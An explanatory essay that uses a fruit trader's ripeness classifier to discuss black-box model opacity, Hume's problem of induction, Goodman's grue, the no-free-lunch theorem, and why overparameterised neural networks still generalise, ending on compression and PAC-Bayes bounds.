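# Induction, generalisation and the explanation of black-box predictive models

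## What is a black-box predictive model?

A black-box predictive model is a rule that a computer has derived from past examples, and that people can use to make predictions without being able to follow how it reaches them. For example, a bank clerk can see an applicant's details and the model's refusal, but not why those details led to a refusal. Some models are black boxes because their owners keep them secret, and others because nobody, including their makers, can follow them. Both kinds share the same statistical set-up, which a small example with fruit can introduce.

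### Learning a rule from examples

A trader wants to tell ripe fruit from unripe without cutting it open. She scores the colour and softness of 100 fruits from 0 to 10, then cuts each one open and records whether it was ripe. The two scores are the inputs, and "ripe" or "unripe" is the label. In supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that works from labelled examples, an algorithm searches a set of candidate rules for one that reproduces the labels from the inputs. The rule it selects is the model, which some researchers call the prediction function. The model returns "ripe" or "unripe" for any colour and softness, including combinations that were not among the 100 fruits. A model that sorts cases into categories is called a classifier. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) begins with nearly the same example, in which a newcomer to a Pacific island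 has to learn which papayas taste good.

Training is this search, and it usually works by reducing error. The algorithm might start by classifying every fruit that scores above 5 on both scales as ripe, count the mistakes, move one of the two thresholds slightly, and keep the change if the count falls. It stops when no small change lowers the count. The training error is the share of the training fruits that the final model gets wrong. If the trader used 80 of her fruits for training and the model misclassifies 4 of them, the training error is 5 per cent.

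A low training error does not by itself show that a rule will predict well. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate this with an example, adapted here to ripeness. If the training data contain a fruit with exactly the same colour and softness as the new one, the rule returns the recorded label; otherwise it returns "unripe". Its training error is zero. But when measurements are finely graded, a new fruit almost never matches an old one exactly, so the rule calls practically every new fruit unripe. If half the fruit on the market is ripe, the rule is wrong about half the time. Statisticians call this overfitting. The usual remedy is to favour some candidate rules over others before looking at the data, a preference known as inductive bias.

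The trader wants a low error on fruit she has not cut. The true risk of a model *h* is the probability that it mislabels a new case drawn at random from the source of its training data, written P(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) for a case with inputs *x* and true label *y*. Generalisation means predicting correctly on cases that were not in the training data, and the generalisation gap is the true risk minus the training error. Some of the risk may be unavoidable, since two fruits can have the same colour and softness but differ in ripeness, and no rule based only on those two inputs gets both right.

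Nobody can compute the true risk directly, because that would require the whole supply of fruit, past and future. The trader can estimate it using the 20 of her 100 fruits that she kept out of training. The model's error on those 20 is its test error. If it gets 2 wrong, the test error is 10 per cent and her best estimate of the generalisation gap is 5 percentage points. This estimate is rough because, with so few fruits, one more mistake would have raised the test error to 15 per cent.

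The estimate also assumes that the training fruits, the test fruits and the fruits she will meet later all come independently from one fixed source. Twenty fruits from a single branch would not be independent, because one ripe fruit makes the next more likely to be ripe. The source would not be fixed if the orchard or season changed. She doesn't need to know anything else about the source, not even how common ripe fruit is. If the assumption holds and she tests the finished model on many fresh sets of fruit, the test errors will average out to the true risk, though the error on any one set may differ from it by chance.

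A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. If the trader starts buying from an orchard whose variety stays green when ripe, her model will reject good fruit because it depends heavily on colour. She cannot use the 10 per cent test error to estimate how often this will happen. Researchers call cases from the original source in-distribution and cases from any other source out-of-distribution.

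### Why publishing the weights is not enough

The models so far are easy to understand, and the trader's two thresholds fit in a sentence. Models such as neural networks are more opaque. They consist of many small calculations, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The results become the inputs of the next layer. In the fruit example, a network with two middle neurons and one output neuron has nine adjustable numbers: four weights from colour and softness to the middle neurons, two weights from those neurons to the output, and three constants. Training usually starts the weights at random values. After each small batch of examples, the algorithm shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces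 the error, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of the numbers along the way.

A patient person can trace any prediction by hand when a network has nine numbers, but networks that recognise photographs have millions. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines well. After training, researchers have every weight and can calculate any quantity inside the network. Yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt that they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

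Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding needs a compact description, and that a trained network may not have one. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparably short recipe for Go, and a network that plays Go well carries the complexity of the game in its weights. The same seems to hold for photographs. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, did not readily shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of the smaller versions either. Publishing the weights therefore gives a complete description of the network but not a compact one. Lillicrap and Kording allow that somebody may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks briefly.

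### Secrecy and two kinds of opacity

People also call a model a black box when they are not allowed to inspect it. One example is COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, note that it is proprietary but, judging by its documentation, not too complex to understand. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases where only the people affected by a decision do not know the reasons for it. For example, a bank may tell a customer only that the system declined the application, although the bank could find out why. Müller calls it "standard opacity" when the bank's own analysts cannot find out either.

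Disclosure solves the bank customer's problem but not the analysts'. In November 2025 Ai2 (2025), an American research institute, released Olmo 3, a family of language models (models that predict text), together with the entire training dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words and fragments of words. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by a member of the team, also lists the code, the training logs and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The larger version has 32 billion weights. Hardly anything about it is secret, yet nobody can tell from the release why it continues a given sentence as it does.

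A model is opaque, as distinct from secret, when people cannot follow what it has learned or how it came to learn it. Doboszewski and Elder credit the philosopher Florian Boge with separating these two kinds of opacity in 2022. If the trader replaces her thresholds with a large network, she may be unable to tell what it has learned, such as which patterns in colour and softness its predictions depend on. She may also be unable to tell how it learned them, that is, how her 80 fruits and the training procedure led to these weights and not to others. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, use the terms prediction opacity and learning opacity, and point out that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand how their network learns.

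Either kind can occur without the other. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) draws a closely related distinction between not being able to say why a network gives a certain output for a certain input and not being able to say how the training data produced its weights. He takes a model that everyone finds transparent, adds one property, and checks whether it becomes opaque. A small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, is easy to read. If it has a million questions, nobody can take it in, although each of its numbers still comes from simple counts over the training data that anyone could check. By contrast, a person can see what a network with only two weights computes, but if it was trained on small batches in a random order that nobody recorded, nobody can say why the weights ended up where they did, since another order might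 have produced other weights.

Søgaard concludes that size is enough to make a finished model opaque, and that training in batches whose order matters is generally enough to make its origin opaque. Nonlinearity, which many authors blame, is not enough for either, because small decision trees are nonlinear and readable. The Olmo 3 release includes logs and checkpoints that supply much of the record missing for the two-weight network, but a history of billions of weights changing over trillions of tokens is itself too large for anyone to follow.

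Opacity also depends on the person and the time. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whom Müller quotes, defines a process as opaque to someone who does not at that moment know all of its elements that matter for knowledge. Research can therefore reduce opacity, but Stein and Raidl argue that some sources of learning opacity, such as sensitivity to the random starting weights, are so basic to how networks learn that removing them would change the method itself.

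### Trust, reliability and faithfulness

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, distinguishes trusting a prediction from trusting a model. A doctor who reads that a model predicts flu has to decide whether to act on that prediction for this patient. Whoever installs the model in the clinic has to decide whether it will behave reasonably with all future patients. The trader could sensibly rely on her model all season and still doubt its prediction for one oddly mottled fruit.

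A model that nobody should deploy can also make a long run of correct predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, which was right on 94 per cent of held-out posts. When they used LIME to explain one of its predictions, the words that influenced it included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection, so the test error could not reveal the fault. The classifier would probably have been much less accurate on posts from another source that lacked this formatting.

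Reliability is how often a model's predictions agree with the facts over some range of cases. The newsgroup classifier was reliable within its own collection, but that gave no reason to expect it to be reliable outside it. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. The question of faithfulness hardly arises for models that Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, call intrinsically interpretable, because people can follow their workings directly. To explain a black box, someone has to apply a separate method after training, and the resulting post-hoc explanation may not match the model. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, and ask only that it match the model's behaviour near the case being explained.

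An unfaithful explanation can do damage even when every prediction is correct. Suppose colour and softness rise together in the trader's first orchard, and her network uses only colour. An explanation that lists softness as the main reason would look sensible and fit every prediction she checked, but it would leave her unprepared for the orchard where ripe fruit stays green.

Before the trader relies on the network, she needs an answer to the problem of induction, which asks what justifies drawing conclusions about fruit she has not cut from fruit she has. A low test error helps only if the source of the fruit stays the same, which is itself a claim about fruit she has not yet seen. She also needs to know what she would gain by understanding the network. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can establish the reliability of an opaque method without examining its inner workings, provided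 that other methods give independent checks on its results. Wetzel and colleagues count interpretation as crucial for trust, because it lets scientists check that predictions rest on meaningful patterns rather than artefacts of the data. If Wetzel and colleagues are right, the remaining questions are which tools supply that understanding and whether their output is faithful enough to give the trader a reason to trust her network or stop using it.

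## What justifies a prediction about unseen cases?

A trader who found that nearly all the soft fruits she cut were ripe expects the next soft one to be ripe too. Philosophers call this step from observed cases to unobserved ones an inductive inference, and every prediction by a trained model depends on one. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what reason anyone has to make such inferences. Philosophers have offered many answers since, but none has won general agreement.

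### Hume's dilemma

In Hume's example, bread of a certain appearance has always nourished the people who ate it, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, sets out Hume's argument premise by premise, beginning with an assumption behind this inference, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson calls this the Uniformity Principle. Anyone who wants to justify the expectation about the next loaf has to justify the principle, and Hume thought only two kinds of argument could do that.

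One kind is pure reasoning, the sort that proves theorems in arithmetic. It can establish a claim only if denying the claim leads to a contradiction. But Hume wrote that "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". People can easily imagine a loaf that looks like all the others but is poisonous, so pure reasoning cannot prove the principle.

The other kind relies on experience. The trader might point out that fruit has behaved consistently for years, or that her earlier predictions came true. Both are facts about the past. To conclude that the consistency will continue, she has to assume that the future will resemble the past, which is what she set out to show, so her argument is circular. Hume concluded that no reasoning supports inductive inferences and that people draw them from habit. He did not advise anyone to stop, and even suggested that this instinct may serve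 people better than slow, fallible reasoning.

Some philosophers have tried to avoid the first half of the dilemma by proving only that the next loaf will *probably* nourish. Suppose someone draws 100 balls from an urn, putting each one back, and 90 are white. By a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814, the probability that the next ball is white is (90 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 0.89. This result follows from two assumptions that pure reasoning does not establish. The first is that every mixture of colours was equally likely before the first draw, and the second is that the draws come independently from an urn whose contents stay the same. The trader assumes something very close to the second when she relies on her test error.

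Others accept that arguing for induction from its past success is circular, but deny that this does any harm. They say the argument *uses* induction but does not list its reliability among the premises. But bad rules can support themselves in the same way. Counterinduction, for example, is the rule of expecting the opposite of what has mostly happened. Its predictions have mostly failed so far, so by counterinduction they will mostly succeed from now on. The philosopher David Papineau replies that the argument from past success is meant only to check that the beliefs of someone who already trusts induction are consistent with one another, not to convert a sceptic.

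Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument and looked for a weaker defence of induction. He compared someone who relies on induction to a doctor who does not know whether an operation will work but knows that nothing else could. If the share of ripe fruit among soft fruit settles towards some limit, a trader who keeps projecting the share she has seen so far will eventually come close to that limit. Critics answered that countless other rules would also bring her close to it eventually, and that the defence does not restrict what she may predict after only 100 fruits.

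### One record, two predictions

Even if Hume granted that the future resembles the past, the trader would need to know in which respects. Henderson gives the example of someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far, which doesn't justify expecting them to be under 40 on the next one. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened this point in 1955 by inventing the word "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.

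Every emerald examined so far has been green. Since they were all examined before *t*, they were also all grue. The same form of inference therefore leads to two conclusions, that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue. Both fit the record equally well, but the first implies that an emerald first examined after *t* will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

"Grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words are taken as basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* shows this with a second word, "bleen", which means blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise. The two vocabularies are exactly symmetrical, so no test of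 form can separate them. Choosing the simpler rule doesn't settle the matter either, because the ranking of any finite set of rules by length of description depends entirely on the language used to describe them, as Muhlstein (2020) proves in *The Relativity of Induction*.

Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions and hardly anyone has used "grue". This describes how people choose between the two words, but gives no reason to think the choice leads to true predictions.

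The trader's data have the same weakness. The rules "soft fruit is ripe" and "soft fruit is ripe until 1 June and unripe afterwards" make the same mistakes on fruit she cut in May. An algorithm that compares rules only by training error cannot choose between them.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved a general result of this kind about learning algorithms, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal that differ in temperature, colour and smell. The same counting argument applies to fruit.

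Suppose the trader records only whether a fruit is red or green, soft or hard, and fragrant or scentless. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of fruit. Suppose too that the fruit of each kind is either all ripe or all unripe. She has cut fruit of six kinds, and found the three soft kinds ripe and the three hard kinds unripe. She has never cut a green fragrant fruit, whether soft or hard.

There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the eight kinds as ripe or unripe, and her data rule out all but four, because each of the two missing kinds could still be either. The table shows how three learners do on those two kinds. The first has concluded from the data that soft fruit is ripe. The second has concluded from the same data that hard fruit is ripe. The third ignores the data and calls everything unripe.

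| True labels of the missing kinds | Soft is ripe | Hard is ripe | All unripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| soft one ripe, hard one ripe | 1 of 2 right | 1 of 2 right | 0 of 2 right |
| soft one ripe, hard one unripe | 2 of 2 right | 0 of 2 right | 1 of 2 right |
| soft one unripe, hard one ripe | 0 of 2 right | 2 of 2 right | 1 of 2 right |
| soft one unripe, hard one unripe | 1 of 2 right | 1 of 2 right | 2 of 2 right |
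| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The only other possible pair of predictions, calling both kinds ripe, also averages 50 per cent. Every learner, however elaborate, must produce one of these four pairs, so none can do better on average than the one that ignores the data. This result holds for each of the 64 ways of labelling the six known kinds, and therefore for all 256 labellings together. It also holds for any training set that omits at least one kind. Wolpert's full theorem extends the result to cases where the inputs do not completely determine the label. The theorem concerns errors on inputs missing from the training data, whereas the true risk also includes errors on new fruit of familiar kinds.

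Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. He applied this even to cross-validation, the standard practice of training several methods on part of the data and keeping the one that does best on the rest. In his view, this practice has no more formal justification than keeping the one that does worst.

This conclusion depends on giving the four rows equal weight in the average, which assumes in advance that the six known kinds, in which softness and ripeness always matched, are no evidence about the other two. Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that this assumption describes a universe in which learning is impossible. Wolpert agreed that some algorithms do better than others in practice, but argued that anyone who relies on an algorithm still has to show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has just as much need to justify the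 equal weights, and they doubt that it makes sense to assign chances to the ways the world might be.

A weaker result holds without the equal weights. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. In the third row of the table, for instance, the first learner gets both kinds wrong and the second gets both right. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version for the true risk. If the sample is no larger than half the number of possible inputs, for every learner there is a source of data on which its expected risk is at least 25 per cent, although another learner would make no errors.

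### Why every learner needs a bias

A learner can therefore succeed in some situations only by having an inductive bias that makes it fail in others. If the trader decides before cutting any fruit to consider only rules that depend on at most one feature, she has eight candidates: two for each of the three features, plus "always ripe" and "always unripe". Of the four labellings that fit her data, only "soft is ripe" is among these eight, so she can now predict whether each of the two missing kinds is ripe. When all 256 labellings were candidates, the same data gave her no reason to prefer either prediction for either kind.

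The restriction can prevent her from finding the right rule. If soft fruit is ripe except when it is green and fragrant, no rule on her list is correct, and she could cut fruit of all eight kinds without finding the one that is. Another learner whose longer list included that rule would find it.

The no-free-lunch theorem does not show that all learners are equally justified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that it concerns learners whose only input is data, whereas many standard methods also require the user to supply a set of candidate rules. The most common of these methods, empirical risk minimisation, picks the candidate with the lowest training error. Any bias towards softness over colour comes from the trader's list of candidates, not from the method.

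If the examples come independently from one fixed source, the method also guarantees that the true risk of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln *N* / (2*n*)) on average, where *N* is the number of candidates and *n* the number of examples. With eight rules and 80 fruits, the bound is about 11 percentage points, and with 8,000 fruits it is about 1 point. For infinite sets of rules, statisticians replace ln *N* with other measures of how rich the set is.

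A method that picks the candidate with the *highest* training error would choose "hard is ripe", the second learner in the table, from the trader's data. By the same mathematics, its true risk approaches that of the worst candidate on the list. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it an aberration to say that this method is as justified as one that picks the candidate with the lowest training error. They give a parallel argument for cross-validation, which comes close to the best of the methods it compares, while its reverse comes close to the worst.

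This is consistent with the tie in the table. If the labels of a very large number of inputs were random, all eight rules would be wrong about half the time. The guarantee would still hold, but it would be useless. Adopting a list of candidates therefore means assuming that at least one of them is wrong much less than half the time. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the result a model-relative justification, where "model" means the whole set of candidates, not the single rule that training produces. If the trader has reason to think her list contains a good rule, she has reason to think the method will find one nearly as good.

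She still has to defend her list of rules. Perhaps she included softness because ripe fruit was soft in earlier seasons, but that is an induction, and so is her belief that the source of the fruit stays fixed. Both rest on earlier inferences with their own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald expect anyone who traces these inferences back to leave machine learning within a few steps and reach Hume's original problem. They think the no-free-lunch theorem neither solves that problem nor makes it worse. They add that deep neural networks are a harder case, because it is disputed whether the method can be cleanly separated from the set of candidates. The trader can write down her eight rules and argue for them, which nobody can do for a large network.

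### Is reliability enough?

Some philosophers ask less of a justification. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, credits Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni with starting a small wave of philosophical interest in learning theory in 2007. Harman and Kulkarni treat the problem of induction as a question about how reliable inductive methods are, and learning theory gives exact answers to some questions of that form. A set of rules is learnable if, for any margin and level of confidence the trader names, say 5 percentage points and 95 per cent, some sample size is large enough to meet them whatever the source of the data. With a sample of that size, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the chosen rule's true risk is within 5 points of that of the best rule in the set.

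The guarantee describes how the method performs over many samples, but the trader has only one. Ian Hacking raised this difficulty about an older argument by Donald Williams, who reasoned that because most large samples resemble the population they come from, any given sample probably does too. Hacking objected that a procedure can be right most of the time without its result being credible on each occasion. Harman and Kulkarni's approach is therefore better suited to choosing a method for repeated use than to judging one mottled fruit. It also assumes that the source is fixed, an assumption Hume would question.

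A supporter can reply that the trader does not have to prove the method reliable. Externalist philosophers hold that a belief can be justified if the method behind it is reliable, whether or not the believer can show that it is. If they are right, the trader may be justified without being able to tell that she is, which is little help when she is deciding whether to install a network.

### Local facts instead of general rules

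Norton (2021), in *The Problem of Induction*, rejects an assumption that Hume's critics and defenders have mostly shared, that good inductive inferences follow universal rules. In an example of Goodman's, one piece of copper that conducts electricity is good evidence that all copper does, but one man in a room who is a third son is no evidence that the other men there are third sons. The two inferences have the same form. According to Norton's material theory of induction, they differ in strength because of background facts. Samples of a metal tend to share their electrical properties, while men in a room need not share their place in the family. If there are no universal rules, nobody has to justify them, and Hume's problem cannot arise in its usual form.

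Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha have made a related criticism of Hume. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one. The trader can then defend her list of rules by appealing to what growers know about this fruit, rather than to a principle about nature as a whole.

Critics reply that background facts can support an inference only if they are true, and that people know most of them through earlier inductions. Norton accepts this but denies that tracing those inductions back leads to ever more general principles. In his view, scientists who trace them back find results that support one another in many directions, and they can adopt a fact provisionally and look for the evidence later. Some of these chains of support form circles, but Norton considers a circle harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the conclusions undetermined,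 and he thinks scientists correct both faults in their ordinary work. *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (Norton, 2024) develops this view.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that Norton escapes the regress, and Henderson finds it unclear whether he can do without general rules altogether. Norton's reply works well against someone who questions one inference and accepts the rest of science, but it is much weaker against someone who, like Hume, questions every inference at once, because the supporting facts are then also in doubt.

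### Prediction without explanation

Karl Popper agreed with Hume that induction has no justification, but denied that science uses it. In his account, scientists make bold conjectures, deduce predictions from them and reject the conjectures whose predictions fail. The step from a failed prediction to a false conjecture is deductive, so Hume's dilemma does not affect it. The physicist David Deutsch adds that a good explanation is hard to vary. The myth that explains the seasons by the goddess Demeter and her daughter's marriage contract is easy to vary, because another god or another contract would explain them just as well.

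*Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) uses these ideas to criticise machine learning. Astronomers can predict that the Sun will die, though nobody has watched it happen, and physicists derived black holes from general relativity before anyone had observed one. Both predictions came from explanations, not from extending a pattern in past observations. Habaraduwa argues that a model merely fitted to data itself needs explaining, and cannot be expected to work on cases unlike its training data. The paper contrasts Johannes Kepler, who explained how planets move, with Carl Friedrich Gauss, who used 22 observations of the asteroid Ceres from 1801 to predict where it would reappear.

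The Gauss example is weaker than it looks. His equation had six adjustable numbers and came from Kepler's laws, so he already had a set of candidate rules from the explanation and only needed the data to select one of them.

Popper's account also has trouble with prediction. At any time, many conjectures have survived every test, and some of them contradict one another, such as "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Wesley Salmon objected that if surviving tests is all that counts, such conjectures are equally good, and nobody has a reason to act on one rather than another. Norton takes Salmon to have shown that scientists who kept strictly to Popper's rules could make no predictions.

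Deutsch's supporters could answer that the grue hypothesis is easy to vary, since any other date would do as well as *t*. That is a sensible reason to prefer "green", but a preference between rules that fit the data equally well is an inductive bias, and it needs defending like any other. John Foster similarly argued that a law of nature limited to one period would be more mysterious than one that always held, but Hume could still ask for a reason to think that the less mysterious law is the true one.

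The Popperians have a stronger case when they say that an explanation helps people see where a rule will stop working. If colour and softness changed together in the trader's first orchard, she could not learn from the fruits she cut there which of the two would still indicate ripeness elsewhere. She could work it out if she knew that ripening softens this fruit whatever the colour of its skin.

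## Why do models that can memorise their data still generalise?

The trader's training error was a usable guide to the true risk because she chose from only eight rules. Every setting of a neural network's weights is also a rule, and a network with millions of weights can often fit any labels, including labels assigned by coin toss. Large networks often reach zero training error and still predict well, although textbooks long warned that a model with no training error has probably memorised its data and will predict badly. Researchers still disagree about why these networks predict well.

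### Capacity

The bound for the trader's eight rules depended on how many rules she had. Counting doesn't work for rules of the form "ripe if softer than *t*", because *t* can be any number from 0 to 10, which gives infinitely many rules. Statisticians instead measure the capacity of a class of rules, which is how flexibly it can fit different sets of labels. The best-known measure, the VC dimension, is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis and is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. A softness threshold can label a single fruit ripe or unripe. But if two fruits differ in softness, no threshold labels the harder one ripe and the softer one unripe, so the VC dimension is 1. Straight lines drawn across a chart of colour against softness can label some sets of three fruits in every way but no set of four, so their VC dimension is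 3.

Capacity matters because the algorithm chooses its rule after seeing the data. Among many rules, some will have a low training error by luck, and the algorithm tends to pick one of those. A property called uniform convergence guards against this. A class of rules has the property if, for any margin and confidence level the trader chooses, a large enough sample will bring the training error of *every* rule in the class within that margin of its true risk, with that confidence, whatever the source of the data. This includes the rule the algorithm picks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a class has this property if and only if its capacity is finite.

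Statisticians traditionally looked for a class of rules rich enough to contain a good one but not so rich that the algorithm fits noise, because even the best rule in a very limited class may be poor. Another option, called regularisation, is to allow a rich class but penalise complexity, so that the algorithm accepts a few training errors in return for a rule from a simpler part of the class.

The theorem resembles Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses, but it concerns the simplicity of the class of rules, not of the individual rules, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. For example, the rules "ripe if sin(*αx*) is positive", where *x* is softness and *α* is the only adjustable number, are all short. Yet the class has infinite capacity, because a large *α* makes the wave oscillate so fast that, for suitably placed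 fruits, some value of *α* reproduces any pattern of labels. Conversely, the trader could replace her eight rules with eight that each take a page to write down, and her guarantee would be just as strong.

### Networks that fit random labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested whether this theory could explain the success of neural networks. They used standard image collections such as CIFAR-10, which holds 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They replaced the training labels with random ones, so that there was no pattern to learn, and trained popular networks on them. The networks still fitted the training labels almost perfectly. With ten classes, a model trained on random labels can be expected to get about 90 per cent of new pictures wrong, so its generalisation gap is about 90 percentage points. When trained on the true labels, the same networks had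 a low error on both the training pictures and new ones.

The experiment makes it hard to defend the classical explanation by saying that a network can express a vast number of rules but training only ever reaches a small, simple subset of them. If the reachable rules had formed a low-capacity class, the training error would have stayed close to the true risk, and the networks would have got most of the random labels wrong. Zhang and colleagues also switched off three common forms of regularisation. Accuracy on new pictures fell slightly but remained good, so regularisation was not the main reason the networks generalised.

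A short proof by Sterkenburg and colleagues shows why no refinement of the classical bounds could cover models that fit noisy labels perfectly. Suppose that some fruits with the same colour and softness differ in ripeness, so that even the best possible rule errs with probability *q*. A model that fits its training data perfectly has zero training error, so the gap between its training error and its true risk equals the true risk, which is at least *q*. If *q* is 10 per cent, the gap is at least 10 percentage points whether the trader has cut 80 fruits or 80 million, but uniform convergence would require it to shrink towards zero as the sample grows.

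A gap of that size can be harmless. Suppose the trader has a threshold rule that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, which is the best any rule can do. For each training fruit the rule got wrong, she adds an exception that returns the recorded label for any fruit with exactly that colour and softness. Her training error is now zero. The exceptions almost never apply to new fruit, so her true risk is still 10 per cent. Unlike the memorising rule, hers still gives sensible answers for unfamiliar fruit. Peter Bartlett, Andrea Montanari and Alexander Rakhlin found a similar structure in linear models and simplified networks, where the learned function is the sum of a smooth part that predicts and a spiky part that fits the noise. Researchers call this benign overfitting or benign interpolation.

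### Why adding parameters can reduce the error

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a related pattern called double descent. As they made a model larger, its test error first fell and then rose, as the classical theory suggests. The error peaked around the size at which the model could first fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that size it fell again, in some cases below its earlier minimum.

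A linear formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the trader predicts a ripeness score by multiplying each feature of a fruit by an adjustable number and adding up the results. With 80 training fruits and 5 features, the formula is too rigid to follow every measurement error. With 80 features, there is generally exactly one set of numbers that fits all 80 scores. That set has to reproduce the measurement errors, and may include huge positive and negative numbers whose effects cancel on the training fruits but not on new ones. With 800 features, infinitely many sets fit, and the training method determines which one she gets.

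Of all the solutions that fit the data, the usual training method for linear models, started from zero, finds the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients). If the data require only that *a* + *b* = 2, then *a* = 101 and *b* = −99 would fit, but the smallest-norm solution is *a* = *b* = 1. Adding features can lower the smallest norm but cannot raise it, because the old solution is still available with zeros for the new features. The larger formula can therefore produce a gentler function than the one with 80 features.

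The pattern is not new or limited to neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it back at least to 1989, and Belkin and colleagues also found it in random forests, which combine many decision trees. Alicia Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that for several such methods the second descent disappears when error is plotted against the effective number of parameters instead of the raw count. They did not examine deep networks.

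The linear example shows why a larger model can fit the data with a smaller norm, but it does not explain why functions with a small norm should predict ripeness, or anything else, more accurately.

### A bound based on file size

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory. He thinks a learner can keep every rule and avoid overfitting by favouring some over others, which he calls a soft inductive bias, and that it was a mistake to assume rules must be excluded. One of his examples is a polynomial with powers of *x* up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power. When the data lie on a simple curve, the fitted polynomial relies mostly on low powers and predicts well. When the data are pure noise, it uses the high powers to fit the data perfectly. Wilson also uses a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, to reproduce results from Zhang and colleagues. It fits CIFAR-10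 perfectly even when some labels are wrong, and its accuracy on new pictures declines gradually as the share of wrong labels rises.

The theory Wilson has in mind measures each rule by the length of its description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it, in a programming language fixed beforehand. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed giving each rule a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ before seeing any data, so that every extra bit halves the weight. A set of such weights is called a prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies

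true risk ≤ training error + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*)),

where *n* is the number of training examples.

The proof starts with a single rule chosen in advance. The probability that its training error is too low by more than *ε* is at most e^(−2*nε*²). Setting this equal to δ × 2⁻ᴷ, the failure probability allowed for each rule, and solving for *ε* gives the square root above. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights 2⁻ᴷ add up to at most 1, so the probability that the bound fails for at least one rule is at most δ. The bound also covers the trader's eight rules. She could number them with 3 bits each, and K ln 2 would then be 3 ln 2 = ln 8, the term in her earlier bound.

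Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, but any compressed file that reproduces the model gives an upper limit on the program's length. Suppose a model has been trained on a million examples and δ is 0.05. If the model compresses to 50,000 bits, about 6 kilobytes, the square root is 0.13, so the true risk is at most 13 percentage points above the training error. If it has 10 million weights and needs 10 bits for each, *K* is 100 million and the square root is 5.9. Statisticians call this bound vacuous because it gives no information, since no error rate can exceed 1. With a million examples, the bound becomes vacuous once the file exceeds about 2.9 million bits, even if the training error is zero.

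PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single model to a probability distribution over models. Someone chooses a prior distribution *P* before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution, *Q*. A standard version replaces the square root with

√((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*n*/δ)) / (2*n*)),

where KL(*Q*‖*P*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *Q* has moved from *P*. If *Q* is a single model with prior weight 2⁻ᴷ, the divergence is *K* ln 2, and the two bounds are nearly the same.

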